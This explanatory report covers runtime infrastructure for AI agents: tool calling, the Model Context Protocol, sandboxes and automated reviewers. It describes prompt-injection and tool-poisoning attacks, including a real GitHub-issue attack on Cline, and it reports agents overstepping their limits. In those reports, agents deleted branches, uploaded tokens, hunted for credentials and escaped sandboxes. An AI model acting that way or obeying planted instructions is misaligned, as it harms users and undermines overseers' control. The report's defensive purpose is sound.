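# Agent runtime infrastructure: sandboxes, browsers, guardrails and trust layers for autonomous AI agents

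## What an agent runtime does and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. The agent runtime is the software around the model that turns its text into commands, clicks and payments, and controls which of them take effect. The harness is the central program in the runtime. It runs the loop, passes the model's requests on for execution and returns the results. Developers have added isolated machines, content filters, approval steps, identity systems and monitoring around the harness, usually in response to a failure.

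The terms for the software around an agent's model are not yet settled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses "harness" for everything between a model and its environment, including permission rules and the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and system functions a program can reach. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) reserves "runtime infrastructure" for systems that intervene while an agent is working, which excludes logs that people read afterwards. The surrounding software matters a great deal. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on one set of 50 programming tasks.

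### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and push the fix to a new branch. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the developer's request, standing instructions, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. It then sends the prompt to the model. The model generates text in reply, which is either a message for the developer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, a command or an outside service.

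*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces one such exchange from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's reply names the tool `shell`, gives the command `cat README.md` (print the contents of that file) and includes an identifier. The harness checks a request like this against any rules in force, and a shell on the developer's machine runs the command. The harness then adds the file's contents to the prompt, under the same identifier, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

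In all of this, the model has produced only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the harness had discarded the request, the file would not have been read. The same is true of a deletion, an upload or a payment. There is always a program between the model's request and its effect, and that program can refuse the request. Most of the safeguards in an agent runtime depend on this.

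Developers cannot always block a tool call at the point they would like. Some tools run on the model provider's servers. For example, when Claude calls Anthropic's web search, Anthropic usually runs the search and feeds the result back to Claude before the developer's application receives anything. In Codex, the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Bolin notes that tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting models to outside services, must enforce their own limits.

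A single call can run a lot of code. Approving a request to "run the tests", for example, runs the code in the test suite and in the packages it loads. Checking the request doesn't reveal most of that code, so the process that executes it also needs limits.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the ways an agent can do damage by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outsider.

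User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent with broad write access for installing software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not among the staff who hold such privileges.

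In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. One agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user would have approved. A model can also misidentify what it is acting on, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. It can also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice when it introduced auto mode.

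Better models may not shrink this category, because although they make fewer mistakes, they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal evaluations and compromised outside systems.

The outsider, finally, can plant text where the agent will read it, or attack the runtime's software by conventional means.

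US officials draw much the same distinction between models that err and models under attack. A government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists attacks and planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models that still do harm. NIST, the US standards institute, writes that a model may take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

The distinction matters because a company can estimate from its own logs how often a model errs in ordinary work, whereas an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of resistance to planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them. Repetition alone would produce a rise of roughly that size, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each give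 just under a 10% chance of at least one success. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance when attackers can easily try many times.

Some cases fall under more than one heading. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attacker's instructions came through the user, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack.

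### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Usually the attacker plants it in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The term dates from 2022. David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

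The title's comparison is with an old attack on databases, in which somebody types a command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the data from the command so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking the untrusted text as data. But David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed the database one. He advises designers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its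 authority.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the model can do. In a chatbot, it may produce a misleading answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same attack on an agent can run code or leak data.

### Blast radius and two kinds of control

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Reducing the worst case requires restricting the agent's access, because making a failure less likely doesn't limit the damage it could do. For example, an agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, whatever instructions it follows.

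Controls on an agent can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary code or the operating system enforces the same way every time. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, and on a developer's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. The harness also describes these limits in the model's prompt, but they hold even if the model ignores the description.

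A probabilistic control depends on a model's judgement, so it makes mistakes. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Claude Code has an automated reviewer, a model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic initially reported that this reviewer had a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 17%, the latter measured on only 52 real overeager actions. Human approval is no more certain. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and paid less attention to each as requests piled up.

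Deterministic controls work against all three sources of harm at once. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter who or what tries to get it. But these controls enforce only the rules people write, and those rules are sometimes wrong. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had an allowlist (a list of permitted network destinations) that included Anthropic's own service. An outside party showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concedes that the allowlist worked as designed.

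A fixed rule also cannot determine whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the branches on a shared server, because that requires a judgement about what somebody wanted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

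Combining controls helps, but they fail separately. Gertler and colleagues observe that an agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the wrong files in its own workspace, and that a cautious approval policy cannot constrain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

### One task, step by step

In the example of the developer with the failing test, the agent begins by reading the issue thread where users have discussed the bug. In one comment, a stranger tells AI agents to install a certain package and post the machine's access tokens to a web address. At this step, the content screening layer looks for planted instructions before the text reaches the model. If the agent opens the thread in a browser where the developer is logged in, restrictions on the browser matter too.

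Something close to this happened in February 2026, when an attacker targeted Cline, a coding tool, through its automated handling of GitHub issues. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* reports that the attacker combined prompt injection with a second weakness to get publishing credentials, and that someone then used a stolen token to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline called the added software non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked, so the damage was much smaller than the access would have allowed.

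Next the agent installs a package, which it can download only if network control allows it. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A package can run code as it installs, and the tests also run code, so both steps depend on the sandbox too. If the package is hostile, the sandbox determines which files it can read, and network control determines where it can send them.

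Then the push fails because the agent has no access token. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Credential handling keeps tokens out of the places an agent can search. Identity systems establish which agent is making a request and on whose behalf, so the developer can grant it access to only this repository. A rule in ordinary code, outside the model, can restrict the push to the new branch.

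After delivering the fix, the agent tries to delete the old branches. The developer mentioned tidying up, but may have meant only the copies on the laptop. The relevant layer here is an action gate, a check that must approve a tool call before it runs. Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to block this case because the request is vague and the deletion is irreversible. If the gate misses it, the developer needs a recovery layer, such as a backup of the branches. Monitoring covers the whole run and gives someone a chance to stop an agent whose steps look harmless individually.

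### The order in which the layers arrived

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced function calling, which gave developers a more reliable way to get tool calls from a model. The announcement already warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to do things nobody intended. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before any action with real-world impact. The Model Context Protocol followed in November 2024 and made many more tools easy to connect.

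In 2025 coding agents moved onto developers' own machines. OpenAI launched the Codex command-line tool that April. Claude Code at first asked permission for every write, shell command and network request. Users tired of this within weeks, and Anthropic later added a sandbox that cut permission requests by 84%. The same year, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published what David C considers one of the first major works on limiting prompt injection through the design of the whole system. Progress on agent identity has been slower. In 2026 Anthropic was still asking whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions.

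Automated reviewers reached users in 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced one as a research preview in March and OpenAI released its own for Codex in April. On 1 May the six security agencies published guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but practice was moving the other way. Automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced, and in late October the company began extending it to most Claude apps. Anthropic says the reviewer "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

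## Connecting models to tools: function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Function calling gave developers a dependable way to get structured requests from a model, but they still had to write the code that carried those requests out. For an assistant to read an issue tracker, a developer had to write a connector that logged in to the tracker, translated the model's request into the tracker's format and turned the answer back into text. A second assistant needed its own connector to the same tracker, so ten applications and twenty services could need 200 connectors. If they all follow a shared protocol, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), each needs only one implementation, or 30 in total.

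### One function call

Take a tool that fetches an issue from a tracker. Along with the user's request, the harness gives the model a definition like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_issue",
  "description": "Fetch an issue and its comments",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"number": {"type": "integer"}},
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

The description is plain English, and the model relies on it to choose between tools. The schema specifies the arguments, in this case one whole number that the call must include. If the developer asks about issue 412, the model generates a call:

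```json
{"name": "get_issue", "arguments": {"number": 412}}
```

Ordinary code then fetches the issue and returns a result:

```json
{
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Login test fails on Windows. Comments: ..."}],
  "isError": false
}
```

If no issue has that number, the result contains an error message instead, which the model can use to correct the call and try again.

The field names above are MCP's. Model providers use slightly different names, and the application converts between them. Function calling and MCP are separate interfaces, as AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* explains. The model proposes an operation through function calling, and the application can carry it out through MCP or its own code. An application can also use MCP without a model.

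### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, and it contains the harness. The client, a component inside the host, manages connections. The server is a separate program that offers tools and can also offer ready-made prompts and data to read.

A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host launches it and exchanges messages with it without a network. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, and the client reaches it over the web. In both cases, the client sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools the server offers and a `tools/call` request to use one.

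The Model Context Protocol began as a way to integrate local tools, and its first version did not require remote servers to check who was calling them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later versions added rules based on OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, but authorisation is still optional.

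Adoption grew faster than these changes were made. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Cursor among the products that use MCP. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Usage has also shifted toward tools that change something, rather than only read or compute. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which the share of usage going to such tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

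### What the July 2026 specification changed

Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol client and server opened with a handshake and could then share a session. The protocol then dropped both, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run.

A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The server must check on every call that the caller has a right to use the basket, and not accept the identifier alone as proof.

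A server that needs confirmation partway through a tool call used to send its question over a connection that stayed open. It now returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the database company Supabase says this will let its tools ask the user for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

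The most useful change for security is probably the small requirement that every web request name its method and tool in the headers, the labelled lines before the body. Software between the client and the server can therefore block a particular tool without reading the body.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company behind the issue tracker runs a remote MCP server, and a developer asks an agent to look into issue 412. The client sends `tools/list` and receives definitions for `get_issue` and perhaps a dozen other tools. The host converts the definitions to the model provider's format and puts them in the prompt, and the model generates the call shown earlier.

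The harness checks the call against its rules and may ask the developer to approve it. The client then sends the server a request with `tools/call` and `get_issue` in the headers, the number 412 in the body and an access token that identifies the developer's account. The server checks the token and the argument, looks up the issue in the tracker's database and returns the text. The host adds that text to the prompt, and the model continues.

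Outside text enters the model's context twice in this exchange, once as tool definitions written by the server's operator and once as comments that anyone with a tracker account could have written.

### Hostile descriptions and hostile results

An attacker who controls a server can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. In a demonstration described in the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack did not require a flaw in the trusted server, because the client already had access to the messages and the model was reading both servers' descriptions. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched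 to the hostile one after its second use.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client can ignore the annotations, but it has to give the model the tool's description, because the model needs it to use the tool.

Tool names can also clash, as when two servers each offer a tool called `search`. The NSA warns that if a client doesn't tell the two apart, a malicious tool can take the place of a legitimate one. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name, but cautions that the names servers give themselves may not be unique.

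A benign server can still return hostile results. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a README file containing an attacker's instructions. An audit of the connector covers its code but not the READMEs it loads, which anyone can write. If the agent follows the instructions and sends data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore favours scanning results before the model reads them.

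*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) sorts ten common MCP risks by whether they should be addressed in the server, a gateway or the protocol itself. It concludes that mixing data and instructions in one channel limits how confident anyone can be in MCP's security, even if every part is well built. That seems right about what the model chooses to do, but limits on what the agent can access still hold.

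Tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a server might offer one tool that writes files and another that runs commands after checking their text for forbidden operations. The check doesn't cover the contents of a file that a command runs, so an agent could write a forbidden operation to a file with the first tool and run it with the second. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for such chains. The paper points out that conventional code analysis misses them because neither tool's code calls the other, and the model or the user connects them only at run time.

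### Local and remote tools

A company can read a local server's code, approve one version and keep running it, but a remote server's operator can change the code at any time after approval. The NSA adds that users often get no notice when a connected server gains new capabilities or access.

Local servers carry a different risk because they run with the user's permissions, and an agent's sandbox may not cover them. In Cowork, Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine that confines the agent's code, partly because some need to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. A local server is easier for a company to inspect than a remote one, but a malicious local server can reach more of the user's machine.

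### How common the weaknesses are

The broadest measurement is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness and flagged 11.1% of the servers for a serious one. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them real. After correcting for the error rate of each type of finding, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness. Most of these accept network connections without checking who is calling, often because of careless default settings.

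The scanner found no tool poisoning. Kraishan puts the upper limit at about 0.03% of servers, but this is too low. The scanner could look for poisoning only in the tool descriptions it extracted, which came from 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. The same calculation using 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%. The scanner would also have missed disguised instructions. Even so, crude poisoning appears to be rare in the registry, and ordinary carelessness is much more common.

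Studies of live servers find more exposure. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to collect 28,715 candidate addresses, and confirmed 7,973 of them as working MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication to use their tools. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. The researchers also found at least one flaw in each of 119 servers that used OAuth, though they could test only these servers from start to finish.

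Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further by calling the tools on 414 live servers in July 2026, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Padilla's main figure, that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, is not comparable with the 40.55% above because a server without OAuth may still require a key. The population of servers also changes quickly, with 41.6% of those confirmed in one round gone by the next, three days later.

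Neither the registry studies nor the live studies show whether an attacker could exploit a given weakness through an agent. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scanning 39,884 code repositories for places where a tool's input could reach a dangerous operation, then generating prompts until an agent triggered the flaw. It confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received entries in the public CVE catalogue. The count includes only proven cases in three categories of flaw, so it is a minimum and does not show how common exploitable flaws are.

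Zha and colleagues produced much larger numbers, with 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers. Analysts tested 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved a chain of tools. Most of the full set remains unconfirmed. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites another project in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts from existing scanners, so uncorrected scanner totals deserve little weight.

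*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 published MCP vulnerabilities as of February 2026, most of high or critical severity. It found them in clients and software development kits as well as servers.

### Directories, version pinning and signatures

One response is to let agents connect only to servers that somebody has reviewed. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises treating any others as untrusted, including by testing them on fake data first. The NSA suggests that organisations keep an internal registry of approved servers.

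However, a directory listing does not show that anyone has reviewed the server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found hundreds of hijackable listings across four public directories. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of flaws. Automated scanning can also miss deliberate attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built 120 malicious servers of twelve kinds and tried two scanners, one of which, mcp-scan, detected only four of them.

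Reviews also go out of date. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but 370 servers had moved to a different web host under the same name, and a client cannot tell a routine migration from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) finds less change than Kraishan's study because it follows every server in the registry, including those that never publish an update. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and three-quarters of the servers observed long enough did not change in 89 days. The two studies are roughly consistent, because the servers that changed in Kraishan's data make up 21% of the whole registry.

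Version pinning means recording what someone approved and stopping if it changes. Kraishan recommends that clients record each remote server's host and a digital fingerprint of each local package, and alert the user to any change. Bharti recommends the same approach for descriptions, with periodic sweeps of the whole registry to catch new servers. Rechecking only servers with a history of changes works badly. When limited to 5% of servers, this method caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed.

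The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a client that wants to pin them has to save its own copy of the `tools/list` response. Even then, the operator of a remote tool can change its code without changing its name, description, host or any fingerprint available to the client.

A publisher's signature on a package lets a client confirm who released it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest or the code is safe. Mature software registries have built up this kind of protection over a decade, and Kraishan finds it largely absent from MCP registries. The NSA also recommends signing individual messages, with expiry times so that an attacker can't replay old ones.

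### Gateways and what they miss

An MCP gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's agents and the servers they use. It can hide some tools from an agent, refuse particular calls and keep a single log. The Agentic AI Foundation describes one example, GitHub's system for automated workflows. In that system, a gateway's allowlist determines which tools an agent can see, the MCP server can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions handles writing.

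*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) treats the gateway as one of four places to intercept an agent's actions, alongside the agent's own code, the operating system's kernel and the vendor's product. Errico stresses that some violations appear only across several calls. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but doing one straight after the other leaks the records. To catch this, a gateway has to connect the calls. The July 2026 specification removed the session identifier that might have helped, although it documents a way for requests to carry tracing identifiers.

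A gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. It can log a call to a remote server and the reply, but not what the server did in between or where else it sent the data. It also can't monitor commands that an agent runs in a shell. The NSA considers MCP-aware proxies immature and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

Local servers are the largest gap. The host starts them on the user's machine and communicates with them without using the network, so a network gateway never receives their messages. Any user can add one by editing a settings file in their own profile. *Detecting Shadow AI* therefore searches the machine itself for those files and for the processes that agents start. Detecting a local server doesn't restrict it, though, and only the operating system can limit which files it can open.

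## Isolating the code an agent runs

The operating system's limits matter most when an agent installs packages and runs tests. In the example of the failing test, `npm install` downloads a package and its dependencies, including any set-up scripts. Nobody on the developer's team has read most of the code that the installation and the tests run. Unless something prevents it, this code runs with the developer's privileges, so it can open anything the developer can, including the keys to the company's servers and the files of every other project.

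Developers took this risk long before agents existed, but agents take it more often. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent starts such programs dozens of times a minute. The agent also chooses the packages and commands itself, sometimes after reading text that strangers wrote.

Four kinds of boundary can contain the code an agent runs: limits on an ordinary process, containers, gVisor and microVMs. They differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the code can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, network connections and hardware. A program opens a file, for example, by making a system call to the kernel. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. A bug in that code can let a program take over the kernel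 and therefore the whole machine.

### Limits on an ordinary process

The lightest boundary is a set of rules that the operating system applies to a process and to every process it starts. On macOS, a built-in system called Seatbelt enforces them. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with some folders missing from its view of the filesystem and others read-only. Landlock restricts a program's access to files and network ports without needing administrator rights. Seccomp blocks system calls that are on a list.

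In the running example, the rules might let the tests write only to the project folder. If a hostile set-up script tries to change the file that configures the developer's command line, the kernel returns an error.

The code still shares the host's kernel, along with any files the rules allow. It can break out only through a kernel bug or a gap in the rules, and gaps are easy to create. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's process sandbox, warns that letting sandboxed code use Docker's control channel effectively gives it access to the host machine.

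Wang and Zheng built a sandbox called Sandlock from Landlock and seccomp, and it adds very little overhead. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds to run in it, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox. A Redis database ran as fast inside it as outside, within measurement noise. Python, Node and common build tools worked unmodified once the researchers had given these programs access to their temporary folders.

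Fixed rules don't suit some tasks. Installing a package requires the network, for example, but running the tests usually doesn't. Sandlock can pause a process as it starts a new program, so the harness can withdraw network access when the tests begin. Checks of this kind go through a supervising program and take longer. They raised the round trip for a small network message from 20 to 55 microseconds, still negligible next to a model call.

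### Containers

A container gives a process its own view of the machine, with a separate process list, separate network interfaces and its own packaged filesystem. An agent can install system software inside the container without changing the host. Linux also caps the memory and processor time a container can use, which protects the host from overload but doesn't prevent code from escaping the container.

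A container still uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one server, using each product's default settings. In Daytona, the only one built on ordinary containers, 10 of 28 probes returned identifying details of the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. The same probes found two such details in gVisor and at most one in each of the three microVM products. These results give an idea of how much a container shares with its host, although reading a serial number does not amount to escaping the container.

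A breach requires a bug in the kernel or in the software that starts the container. shayon.dev cites a flaw in runc, the standard program for starting containers. The flaw, disclosed in January 2024, let a container reach the host's files even though its separate view of the filesystem was intact. Researchers disclosed three more runc flaws in 2025.

Settings can also weaken a container. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default, but its privileged mode removes that filter and several other protections. Coding agents often need to build and run their own containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that doing this inside a container requires elevated privileges that undermine the isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona ran its containers in privileged mode by default.

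### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. When code in the container makes a system call, a program called the Sentry intercepts it and does the work itself. The Sentry reimplements about 200 Linux system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors, and a separate process opens files for it. The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some things, but in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test a filter limited it to 84 system calls.

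An attacker therefore needs two bugs, one in the Sentry and one in the host that those 84 calls can reach. A kernel bug that exposes every ordinary container on a server often doesn't affect gVisor, because the Sentry handles the call itself without passing it to the host.

In exchange, programs run somewhat slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and a slowdown of 20 to 40% in reading files sequentially. The deployment's models took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference. Compatibility is the larger worry, since software written for Linux may depend on details that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

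### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. A microVM is a virtual machine without the emulated hardware that most software no longer needs, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. The best-known software for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its Lambda cloud service.

Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a bug in the processor, in the hypervisor (the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines) or in the monitor, an ordinary program that emulates the machine's disk and network card. These expose far less to attack than a full kernel does. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to be practical.

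MicroVM products vary in how tightly they restrict the virtual machine monitor. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, E2B, which uses Firecracker, limited its monitor to 55 of the host's system calls, while Microsandbox left it to the operator to set a limit.

### Start-up times and overheads

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a breach requires | Start-up time | Cost while running | Source of figures |
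|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits (Sandlock) | The kernel and any files the rules allow | A kernel bug or a gap in the rules | About 6 ms | None measurable on a database | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | A bug in the kernel or the container software | About 260 ms | 24% fewer database requests per second | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | A limited set of the kernel's system calls | A bug in the Sentry, then one in the host | About 200 ms, not measured by the authors | 2–5 ms per new connection, file reads 20–40% slower | Wang and Zheng for start-up, *Caging the Agents* for the rest |
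| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and a few emulated devices | A bug in the monitor, hypervisor or processor | 125 ms | Under 5 MB of memory per machine | Firecracker's specification, as quoted by Docker |

The last two start-up times are not comparable. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an experimental operating system for short-lived cloud programs, measured several systems in the same way and found the opposite order, with gVisor starting roughly ten times faster than Firecracker. Nanvix itself started about a hundred times faster than Firecracker booting Linux from scratch, but only 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and another specialised system. The order probably differs because the figures count different steps, since the Nanvix measurements include setting up network devices and starting the application. An operator can avoid most of the boot time by restoring a snapshot, which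 is a saved copy of a running machine.

These delays matter more when the harness creates new sandboxes often. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would add about 8 seconds every minute, whereas using one container for the whole session would add a quarter of a second in total. Once a sandbox is running, the model is usually the slowest part. *Airlock* (2026) timed the agent OpenClaw in two sandbox designs, and calls to the model took more than 70% of the total time in both.

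### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. The first, claude.ai, is a chat service that can write and run code, for instance to produce a spreadsheet. Anthropic runs that code on its own servers in a gVisor container with a filesystem that lasts only for the session. Because the code doesn't run on the user's computer, the container is meant to protect Anthropic's systems, and its customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude can't access the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

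Claude Code works on a developer's machine and would be of little use without access to the files there. Anthropic could at first rely on permission prompts alone because most users were developers who could read a command and judge what it would do. It later added a process sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. One reason for this choice, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, is that users don't have to set up and manage a container.

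By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the current folder but can read almost the entire computer. That includes the developer's server keys unless someone adds a rule to block access, so preventing a leak depends on the network restrictions. The sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files go through the permission system. Users can also run a local MCP server in the same sandbox.

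Users can also run commands without the sandbox by accident. They have to turn it on, and if it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed that setting. The sandbox can fail to start on recent versions of Ubuntu, where a default security policy blocks bubblewrap until someone adds an exception. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user has to approve, so protection then depends on how carefully they check the request. Administrators can disable these reruns.

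Three vulnerabilities reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 bypassed the user's judgement. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it used to read the project's settings first, and those settings could include commands to run at start-up. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code before answering the question. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before reading the settings.

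The third product, Cowork, does general office work on the user's desktop. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Most developers can work out what this command does, but an accountant shouldn't be expected to. Anthropic concluded that Cowork needed a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it put Cowork in a full virtual machine with its own kernel and filesystem. Apart from Claude's own settings folder, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects, which the user can make read-only or protect against deletion.

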